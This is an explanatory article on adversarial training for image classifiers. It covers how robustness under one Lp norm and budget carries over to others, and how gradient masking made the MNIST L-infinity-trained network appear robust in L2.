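# How robustness from Lp-bounded adversarial training carries over to other norms and budgets

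## Norms, budgets and what containment guarantees

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. An attacker can often fool it with a change to the picture that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. A leading defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered by an attack instead of the originals.

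Before adversarial training begins, whoever runs it has to define a small change by choosing a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change, and a budget, which is a limit on that size. An attacker has no reason to respect either. For example, a network trained to withstand faint changes across a whole image may face an attacker who drastically alters only a dozen values. Cross-norm transfer is the robustness that remains when the attacker uses a different norm from the one used in training.

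### Measuring a change

To the classifier, an image is a list of d numbers, each between 0 and 1 here. MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels per image, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, with 1,000 classes in its standard version. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, its images have d = 150,528. A perturbation is a second list of d numbers, which the attacker adds to the image.

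Four measures of its size recur in the literature:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any one value.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the number of values that changed at all. It is not a true norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves it the same. Some authors count pixels instead of values.

Suppose an attacker changes two values of a CIFAR-10 image, one by +0.3 and the other by −0.4. The perturbation has size 0.4 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2, 0.7 in L1 and 2 in L0. Another attacker shifts all 3,072 values by 0.01. That perturbation has size 0.01 in L-infinity, about 0.55 in L2, 30.72 in L1 and 3,072 in L0. The two perturbations are nearly the same size in L2, but the first is 40 times as large as the second in L-infinity, and the second is about 44 times as large as the first in L1.

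The budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make, and a norm together with a budget makes a threat model. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) also uses them. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker move every value in the picture up or down by as many as eight levels. With 0.5 in L2, the attacker can move a single value through half its range, or all of them by about 0.009. A budget of 12 in L1 lets the attacker change twelve values from zero to full intensity.

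### Training against an attacker

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) and S for the set of allowed perturbations. Training then seeks

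min over θ of the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack returns. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner one with projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a random point inside the allowed set, computes how the loss changes with each value of the image, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, PGD projects the result back to the nearest point inside. After a number of such steps, training updates the weights on the perturbed images, and the attack starts again on the next batch with the updated network. The fast gradient sign method, introduced earlier by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needs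 less computation because it takes only one large step.

PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this for L-infinity perturbations by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest L-infinity attacks they tried.

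The norm determines the direction of each attack step during training. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives the steepest-ascent direction for each norm. Under L-infinity it is the sign of the gradient, so every input value moves by the same amount. Under L2 it is the gradient scaled to unit length. Under L1 only the value with the largest gradient moves, which makes plain PGD very slow and has led researchers to design separate L1 attacks. L-infinity training therefore exposes a network to small changes across the whole input, while L1 training exposes it to large changes in a few values.

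### Testing the result

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an attack may miss adversarial examples that a stronger one would find.

Gradient masking often makes it hard to tell how low robust accuracy really is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, apply the term to a defence that lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as a local gradient that does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but PGD moves in the wrong direction or does not move at all. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found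 that seven relied on this effect.

One remedy is a decision-based attack, which uses no gradients, only the label that the network returns. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies and moves back towards the original. Each round, it takes a random step at constant distance from the original, then a small step towards it, and keeps the new point only if the label is still wrong. The attack was competitive with two well-known gradient attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its median squared L2 perturbation per value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against their 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. On MNIST, the best gradient attack was clearly better. When a decision-based attack succeeds where PGD has failed, gradient masking is the likely reason.

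The other remedy is a fixed set of different attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack, which has no parameters for the user to set, combines two versions of Auto-PGD, one of them with a loss unaffected by rescaling, with FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest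 successful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in nearly every case, and by more than 10% for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one, and the field adopted it for that purpose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had used it to score more than 120 defences by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

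When a test covers several norms, researchers often also report union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack tested. An image counts as a failure if any one attack succeeds, so union accuracy can never exceed the robust accuracy under the worst single norm.

### What follows by containment

Some transfer needs no experiment. If a network classifies an image correctly under every perturbation in some set, it also does so under every perturbation in any smaller set that lies inside. Robustness at 8/255 in L-infinity covers 4/255 and leaves 16/255 open. The same reasoning works across norms, once it is clear which balls fit inside which. (A ball is the set of all perturbations within a budget. In L-infinity it is really a cube, and in L1 a body with sharp corners along the axes.)

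For any perturbation, L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1. The largest absolute entry (L-infinity) cannot exceed the Euclidean length (L2), because the squared length includes the square of that entry. The Euclidean length cannot exceed the sum of the absolute entries (L1), because the square of that sum contains all the squared entries plus cross terms that are never negative. The three norms are equal when the perturbation changes only one input value.

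The bounds in the other direction depend on the number of dimensions, d. If no entry exceeds t in absolute value, the length is at most t·√d and the absolute sum is at most t·d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute sum is at most √d times the length. All three bounds are equalities when every entry has absolute value t.

For general norms, with 1/∞ read as 0, an Lp ball of radius ε contains

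- the Lq ball of radius ε, when q < p;
- the Lq ball of radius ε · d^(1/q − 1/p), when q > p.

Perturbations that change a single value or change all values equally prove that no larger Lq ball fits inside the Lp ball. This maximum radius is the guaranteed radius. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) used the same inequalities to identify when the problem is worth studying. For p < q, neither ball contains the other if the Lp budget lies between ε_q and d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q, where ε_q is the Lq budget. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets satisfy this condition for every pair of norms. For example, Croce and Hein point out in their fine-tuning paper that an L1 ball would need a radius of 96.38 to contain the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, while the usual L1 radius is 12.

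For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4, and the formula gives these guaranteed radii, with their share of the budget that researchers normally test:

| Training | L-infinity (tested: 8/255) | L2 (tested: 0.5) | L1 (tested: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 (all) | 0.031 (6%) | 0.031 (0.3%) |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 (29%) | 0.5 (all) | 0.5 (4%) |
| L1, 12 | 1/255 (12%) | 0.217 (43%) | 12 (all) |

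The L-infinity row has by far the weakest guarantees. An attacker who changes one value by 0.032 has already left the L-infinity ball, although the change is tiny in L2 or L1 norm. L1 training gives the best guarantee for L2, close to half the tested budget, but a poor one for L-infinity.

Containment guarantees robustness within a smaller ball only for images on which the network is robust throughout the larger ball used for training. Adversarial training does not prove that robustness, and the measured robust accuracy may overstate the share of images that have it.

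Image size also matters. The guarantees from L1 to L2, and from either to L-infinity, shrink as the image dimension d grows, but those from L-infinity to L2 and L1 do not depend on d. On ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1. At these budgets, L2 training guarantees about 1.3/255 in L-infinity. L1 training guarantees about 0.66 in L2 but less than half of 1/255 in L-infinity. L-infinity training guarantees 0.016 in L2, under 1% of the L2 budget.

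Any transfer beyond these radii has to be measured, and practical attacks do find adversarial examples beyond them. In their work on provable robustness, Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks within an L1 ball and within an L-infinity ball. None of the adversarial examples from either attack lay inside the other ball, so none were in the region the two balls share, which is all that containment covers. Measured transfer can still far exceed the guarantee, as it does on CIFAR-10 from L-infinity to L2 but hardly at all from L-infinity to L1.

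We can express such results as a retained share, which is a model's robust accuracy under a norm it was not trained for, divided by the robust accuracy of the same kind of model trained for that norm. If an L-infinity-trained model has 30% robust accuracy against an L2 attack and its L2-trained counterpart has 60%, the retained share is one half.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

Containment does not depend on the classifier. A classifier simple enough to solve exactly can help show why robustness might transfer well between one pair of norms and badly between another.

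A linear classifier multiplies each value of the image x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. With weights w, constant b and correct label y = +1 or −1, the margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker with budget ε in some norm can lower the margin by up to ε times the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size at most 1 in that norm. This largest value is the dual norm of the weights, as defined in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008).

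Against a linear model, an L-infinity attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or their L1 norm. An L1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget on the value with the largest absolute weight, so the margin falls by ε times the L-infinity norm of the weights. An L2 attacker moves straight along w, and the margin falls by ε times the L2 norm. L1 and L-infinity are therefore dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that for the usual convex losses the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss at this reduced margin, so PGD is unnecessary for a linear model.

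Two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 can be equally robust in L-infinity but differ greatly in L1 and L2. For example, one weight vector might have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, while the other has 3,072 entries of 1/3,072. Both have an L1 norm of 1, so an L-infinity attacker with budget ε lowers both margins by ε. If both classify an image with a margin of 0.1, both withstand L-infinity perturbations up to 0.1. The effect of an L1 attack depends on the largest weight, which is 1 in the first vector and 1/3,072 in the second. An L1 attacker can therefore overturn the first classifier with a total change of 0.1, all on one input value, but needs a total change of 307.2 to overturn the second. In L2, the required perturbations differ by a factor of about 55.

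Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) measured the same contrast in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* with an evenness score, the L1 norm of the weights divided by d times their L-infinity norm. The score runs from 1/d for a single non-zero weight to 1 for equal weights. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that seek a wide margin, to detect spam and malicious PDF files, then let an attacker alter a growing number of words or keywords. The machine trained with a penalty on its largest weight held up best, as duality predicts for an attacker who makes few but large changes.

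L-infinity training instead favors concentrating the weights on a few image values. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, this training amounts to subtracting ε times the L1 norm of the weights from the margin inside the loss. If that norm is fixed at 1, the average margin (ignoring the constant) is at most a weighted average of what the individual image values contribute, so it can't exceed the largest contribution. If one value tracks the label better than the rest, putting all the weight there gives the largest average margin without increasing the penalty. Training against L1 attacks penalizes only the largest weight, so the others can grow to the same size without adding to the penalty, and the weights tend to even out.

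Ribeiro and colleagues observed the tendency towards few weights in linear regressions fitted to records of 442 diabetes patients. L-infinity adversarial training produced sparse solutions almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, a method that statisticians use because it sets many weights to zero. They also studied a mismatch between norms, using L-infinity attacks on the model that fits the data with the smallest L2 norm. Their upper bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of input values, the same √d that relates L2 to L-infinity in the containment formula.

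It is uncertain how much of this carries over to deep networks. Xu and colleagues' proof that robust training is equivalent to a penalty on the dual norm assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data and that the samples share one overall perturbation budget, whereas image attacks give each image its own. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that the L1 term is inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the network classifies with a comfortable margin, while an ordinary L1 penalty continues to apply. They observed that adversarial training on MNIST made the weights of a deep network markedly more localized, which is consistent with the linear account but doesn't establish it. L-infinity training can therefore favour weights that a sparse attack exploits, but these results don't show that it necessarily does.

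For some data, no choice of weights or architecture can make a classifier robust to both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh construct a simple two-class task, with one strong feature and many weak ones, on which no classifier beats chance when its accuracy is averaged over certain small attacks of both kinds. More robustness to one kind therefore means less to the other. They consider the task much simpler than real images, and present the theorem as a reason to expect such trade-offs in practice, not as proof that they are unavoidable.

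## MNIST: transfer that was an artefact of gradient masking

When Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to withstand L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, it also appeared to become much more robust to L2 perturbations. Later attacks showed that almost none of this L2 robustness was real. Other researchers traced the overestimate to a few weights in the network's first layer.

The network has only two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and the output layer. It classifies 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Mądry and colleagues attacked the trained network with PGD under a range of L2 budgets. They found "quite good accuracy" even at a budget of 4.5, and remarked that perturbations of that size could confuse a person.

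Containment guarantees robustness only up to an L2 radius of 0.3, one fifteenth of the 4.5 budget. With a budget of 4.5, an attacker can shift all 784 pixels by 0.16, which stays inside the L-infinity ball used in training, or turn 20 black pixels white, which is far outside it.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) explained the result geometrically. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which the paper gives as the theoretical upper limit on the network's L2 robustness. But 8.4 is the length of the longest perturbations in the L∞ ball, those at its corners. Any other perturbation of that length changes at least one pixel by more than 0.3, so training never covered it.

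The apparent transfer also affected how researchers compared defences. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) used the network, which had been trained only on L-infinity attacks, as a benchmark for L2 robustness. The stated reason was that the one published attempt at L2 training had produced weaker L2 robustness.

### Sparse examples made on undefended networks

Mądry's group released the network with a public challenge to break it. The rules limited the change to any pixel to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit and used the elastic-net attack, or EAD. Given an original image x₀ and a target class t, EAD looks for the image x that minimises

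c · f(x, t) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The function f falls as the network's score for the target class rises relative to its highest other score. It stops falling once the target leads by a margin κ, known as the confidence. The other two terms penalise the L1 size of the perturbation and its squared L2 length. A binary search over c sets the balance between fooling the network and keeping the change small.

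The weight β controls how sparse the perturbation is. The squared penalty is negligible for a tiny change to a pixel, whereas the L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small the change is, so it pushes tiny changes to exactly zero. With β = 0, EAD becomes the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard L2 attack. Sharma and Chen had the most success with β = 0.01, the largest value they tried.

They computed the EAD perturbations on three undefended networks of the same architecture, then checked whether the defended network also misclassified the resulting images. (Researchers also call this transfer, but it means that adversarial examples carry over between networks, not that robustness carries over between norms.) Because the attack never uses the defended network's gradients, gradient masking in that network cannot interfere with it.

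The table gives their results on 1,000 test digits. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack can produce any wrong label. The perturbation sizes are averages over successful examples, and the PGD rows use the smallest budget that gave the highest success rate.

| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted: PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.9 | 0.60 |
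| Targeted: Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 68.1 | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| Targeted: EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Targeted: EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Untargeted: PGD | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Untargeted: EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Untargeted: EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |

In the targeted case at confidence 30, EAD succeeded more often than PGD with about a quarter of the L1 distortion. In the untargeted case, PGD succeeded slightly more often, but its perturbations were about eight times as large in L1. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's images look much less distorted, even though some pixels change from black to white, and that L-infinity is therefore a poor measure of visible change.

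The untargeted result at confidence 30 is hard to reconcile with good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, since 94.5% of the attacks succeeded with an average length of 4.2. But it doesn't give a robust accuracy at any fixed budget, because the average doesn't show how much the lengths varied. The perturbations are also large. An L1 size of 34.3 is equivalent to turning 34 pixels from black to white, and is over three times the L1 budget that later MNIST studies used. The perturbations are this large partly because fooling a network that the attacker has not examined requires a wide margin on the networks that the attacker has. How small a successful perturbation could be was still unknown.

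### Attacks that need no gradient

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released network directly. They ran many attacks for each norm and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The L2 attacks included PGD and the decision-based Boundary Attack.

For L0, they devised another decision-based method, the Pointwise Attack. It adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the network misclassifies the image. It then goes through the altered pixels one by one, restoring each to its original value if the image stays misclassified. It stops when it can restore no more pixels.

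On the L-infinity-trained network, L2 PGD needed a median perturbation of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack needed only 1.4. At a budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy against PGD and 37% against the Boundary Attack. On an undefended network, PGD was slightly stronger, with a median of 1.1 against the Boundary Attack's 1.2. This reversal is characteristic of gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' own plot had shown a median L2 perturbation above 5.

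Schott and colleagues concluded that the network's adversarial examples in L2 and L0 are as small as those of undefended networks. In L2, the defended network was slightly more robust than this suggests. With all attacks pooled, it kept 35% accuracy at a budget of 1.5, compared with 8% for the undefended network, though the median perturbation sizes were close, at 1.4 and 1.1. In L0, the defended network was less robust than the undefended one. The Pointwise Attack needed to change a median of 4 pixels on the defended network and 9 on the undefended one. At a budget of 12 pixels, the defended network had no accuracy left, while the undefended one still had 19%.

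Tramèr and Boneh then trained MNIST networks of the same architecture separately on each norm, with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. This let them compare the L-infinity-trained network with networks trained for the norm being attacked. They evaluated each network on 1,000 test images with both gradient and decision-based attacks. Their L1 gradient attack, SLIDE, is a variant of PGD that updates many pixels at each step. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The rows for all attacks pool every attack they ran in that norm, including some not listed.

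| Attack | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: PGD | 0.0 | 91.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity: decision-based | 13.0 | 98.5 | 78.5 | 43.5 |
| L2: PGD | 11.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 53.0 |
| L2: Boundary Attack | 31.0 | 14.0 | 81.7 | 69.7 |
| L2: all attacks | 8.5 | 11.3 | 71.8 | 50.6 |
| L1: SLIDE | 13.0 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| L1: Pointwise Attack | 72.1 | 15.0 | 89.7 | 91.6 |
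| L1: all attacks | 12.4 | 12.1 | 68.0 | 78.5 |

Under L2 PGD alone, the L-infinity-trained network was more accurate than the L2-trained network (78.1% against 74.7%), which would give a retained share of 105%. Against all L2 attacks, its accuracy was 11.3% and the L2-trained network's was 71.8%, a retained share of 16%. The undefended network's retained share was 12%. In L1, the retained share was 15% for the L-infinity-trained network and 16% for the undefended one. L-infinity training therefore transferred almost no robustness to either norm at these budgets.

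The decision-based attacks were weaker than PGD or SLIDE against every model except the L-infinity-trained one. Even against that model, PGD was the stronger attack in L-infinity, the norm used for training, so gradient masking weakened gradient-based attacks only in the other norms.

L1 and L2 training carried over to each other much better. The L2-trained network retained 87% of the L1-trained network's accuracy under L1 attacks, and the L1-trained network retained 70% of the L2-trained network's accuracy under L2 attacks. But neither network withstood L-infinity attacks at 0.3, where they kept 0.4% and 0.0%. Containment gives them little help at that budget, because the largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius 2 has a radius of 0.071, and the largest inside an L1 ball of radius 10 has a radius of 0.013.

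### What happens at one background pixel

Mądry and colleagues had already found the relevant weights when they inspected their network, but they did not connect them to the L2 result. The network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales a pixel. The layer then adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output therefore stays at zero until the pixel's brightness passes a threshold, then rises linearly with brightness.

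Tramèr and Boneh read the values off one of the released networks. Two of the three filters have a brightness threshold of 0.3, above which their outputs rise with slopes of about 0.6 and 1.34. The third has a threshold of 0.7 and a slope of about 0.86. The thresholds match the training budget, since an L-infinity attacker limited to 0.3 can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no lower than 0.7.

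The steepest of the filters is ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)), where x is the brightness of a pixel. The L-infinity attacker can raise a black pixel in the background of a digit from 0 to 0.3, but the filter outputs zero over that whole range, so this filter removes the entire perturbation.

An L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can do much more, because it can raise a pixel from 0 to 1, which lifts the output from 0 to 0.94. Four such changes have a combined L2 length of 2, so the attacker can do this at four pixels. An L1 attacker with a budget of 10 can do it at ten. The decision-based attacks proved that adversarial examples of this kind exist.

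PGD has trouble finding them because it chooses each step from the gradient at the current image. At x = 0, the filter is flat, so brightening the pixel slightly has no effect, and the gradient through the filter stays zero until x passes 0.3. The gradient therefore gives PGD no information that a large change would have a strong effect, or about which background pixels matter most. PGD instead uses its budget to follow the gradient that remains from the white pixels and from the other, very weak filters. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so this information is missing for most of the image.

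For white pixels, by contrast, the two filters with a threshold at 0.3 are active at x = 1 and stay active down to 0.7, so their outputs change smoothly over the L-infinity attacker's whole range. Within that range, no pixel that starts fully black or fully white switches a filter on or off. Tramèr and Boneh describe the resulting loss as smooth but flat, which PGD can navigate well. This explains why the L-infinity result is accurate and the L2 and L1 results are misleading.

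Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because of where they start. The Pointwise Attack starts with noise that has already turned some background pixels white, far beyond the threshold, and then removes the noise that isn't needed to fool the model. It therefore doesn't need a gradient at a black pixel to show that brightening it would help. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss for two sample digits along two directions, one found by PGD and one by a decision-based attack. The surface looked like a staircase, and the direction that succeeded was at right angles to the one PGD had explored.

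Schott and colleagues' results contain another sign of this flatness. In case the network's own gradients were faulty, they repeated L2 PGD with gradients estimated numerically, by changing one pixel slightly and observing the output. Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 stayed at 88%. A small change to a black pixel does not bring it to the threshold either, so the estimate should be as uninformative as the true gradient.

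Li, Chen, Wang and Carin (2018) had broken the network with a second-order attack, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They attributed the weakness of ordinary gradient attacks to the small size of the network's gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients should also hinder L-infinity attacks, yet PGD appears to be close to optimal there. Size alone should also matter little to an L2 attack that rescales every gradient to unit length before taking a step. The threshold account, unlike gradient size, explains why the failure depends on the norm.

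### Gradient attacks that get past the threshold

Gradient attacks can still break the network if they search differently. The attack in *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed budget. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss that rewards misclassification. The attack shifts weight towards the loss while the network classifies the image correctly, and back towards the size once the network misclassifies it. The perturbation can therefore grow well beyond its final size before it shrinks.

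On MNIST, this attack starts by changing every pixel at random by up to 0.5 in either direction. About a fifth of the background pixels therefore begin above 0.3, where the filters are active and have a useful gradient. A random start inside an L2 ball of radius 2 changes a typical pixel by about 0.07 at most. This difference probably explains much of the new attack's advantage, though Matyasko and Chau did not test it separately.

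With an L2 budget of 2, PGD with 100 restarts left an L-infinity-trained network with 51.1% accuracy, while the new attack left it with 0.2%. With an L1 budget of 10, the figures were 59.8% and 0.0%. Other gradient attacks that search for a minimal perturbation also did far better than PGD. For example, FAB, which is part of AutoAttack, left 0.7% accuracy in L2 and 3.0% in L1.

Better L2 attacks also restored the expected ranking of defences. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced an L2 attack, DDN, and used it to train networks and, together with two older attacks, to test them. The DDN-trained MNIST network was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network at every L2 budget.

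Matyasko and Chau also measured the average size of the smallest perturbation that their attack found, over all the images that each network had classified correctly:

| Norm of the attack | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.063 | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| L2 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.18 |
| L1 | 5.87 | 2.32 | 10.93 |
| L0 (pixels) | 6.8 | 3.8 | 11.7 |

L-infinity training made the network five times as robust in L-infinity and left its L2 robustness almost unchanged, but it reduced the perturbation needed to fool the network by 60% in L1 and by more than 40% in L0. Tramèr and Boneh had found the L-infinity-trained and undefended networks about equally robust in L1, but their attacks were weaker and probably missed some of the damage. Schott and colleagues' results with the Pointwise attack agree with the later figures, with a median of 4 pixels for the L-infinity-trained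 network and 9 for the undefended one.

The linear classifiers in the previous section may explain why sparse attacks become more effective. L-infinity training tends to concentrate weights on few inputs, and a first-layer filter with a single weight is an extreme case. Such a filter passes on the full brightness of one pixel without combining it with neighbouring pixels. Once a background pixel crosses the threshold, the large weight outweighs the faint signals from the other filters. This explanation is consistent with the measurements, but no experiment has isolated it as the cause.

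L2 training improved robustness in all four norms. The L2-trained network in the table kept 89.7% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, 70.2% at 0.15 and 19.3% at 0.2, before falling to 0.4% at 0.25. The undefended network was already down to 10.5% at 0.09. Tramèr and Boneh's L2-trained network therefore scored 0.4% at 0.3 because that budget was too large for it, not because L2 training gives no L-infinity robustness on MNIST.

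### The collapse just past the training budget

The L-infinity-trained network is also fragile within its own norm. Mądry and colleagues observed that its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's budget passed 0.3. Matyasko and Chau measured the drop in more detail:

| L-infinity budget | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 93.7% | 91.1% | 87.3% | 56.7% | 7.9% |

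They took this network from the public code of the FAB attack and describe its training as following Mądry and colleagues. It classifies 98.53% of unaltered digits correctly, the same figure that *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* gives for Mądry and colleagues' network. The two are probably the same network, but the match doesn't prove it, and Schott and colleagues measured 98.8% for the version they downloaded.

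If this network has the same filters, the threshold can explain the collapse. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker cannot activate any filter from a black pixel. At 0.35, a black pixel can exceed the threshold by 0.05, which gives the steepest filter an output of 0.067. That is a small effect for one pixel, but an L-infinity attacker can change several hundred background pixels at once, or only those that do the most harm. This explanation is an inference from the weights. A direct test would change the thresholds and check whether the collapse then occurred at a different budget.

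Repeating the attack from new random starting points also lowered accuracy far more at a budget of 0.35, beyond the threshold, than at 0.3. At 0.3, a single run of PGD left 91.4% accuracy and the best of 100 runs left 87.6%. At 0.35, a single run left 26.8% and the best of 100 left 10.8%. We would expect this if the attack's success depended on which background pixels the random start happened to push past 0.3.

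Training with a larger budget did not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with L-infinity budgets from 0.1 to 1. Training worked up to 0.3, where robust accuracy was 91.14%. At 0.4, accuracy was 11.35% with or without an attack, which is what a network scores by labelling every MNIST test image a 1. Sharma and Chen considered the failure understandable, because perturbations of that size are plainly visible.

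The task is still possible at 0.4, however, because a threshold at 0.5 would separate black pixels from white ones. Only above 0.5 can an attacker turn the whole image grey and defeat any classifier, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. They had also seen small networks predict a single class when trained against PGD, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. The failure at 0.4 may therefore come from the training procedure or the size of the network. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white and then compares the image with a learned model of each digit. The median L-infinity perturbation needed to fool it was 0.44, against 0.34 for Mądry and colleagues' network. At a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network was more accurate, by 88% to 77%, but at 0.35 the order would have been reversed.

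### Whether the network "overfits"

Schott and colleagues described the adversarially trained network as overfitting the L-infinity norm, and argued in part that it had learned little about digits. Rounding the pixels to black or white gives similar L-infinity robustness without adversarial training, because most MNIST pixels are already black or white. An ordinary network with rounded inputs had the same median L-infinity adversarial perturbation as the adversarially trained one, 0.34, but its accuracy at 0.3 was only 64%, compared with 88%.

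*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had reported the same similarity earlier and also showed that a simple test broke both defences. Rotating each digit by 20 degrees, applying an iterated L-infinity attack and flipping five random pixels reduced accuracy to below 50% for both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network.

Tramèr and Boneh call the charge of overfitting "somewhat unfair", because the network resists L-infinity attacks up to 0.3, which is what it was trained to do. Their theorem about a simple two-class task also gives some reason to think that increasing robustness in one norm may necessarily reduce it in another.

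Tramèr and Boneh are right on the narrow point that this is not overfitting in the usual sense. Overfitting normally means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. This network does well on new digits and under new attacks, as long as the attacks stay within the threat model. Mądry and colleagues had also written that they focused on L-infinity and that broader measures of visual similarity were an important direction for future work. But they were wrong to report substantial L2 resistance. They had measured it with an attack that failed to reveal the network's weakness, and calling the mistake overfitting draws attention away from that attack.

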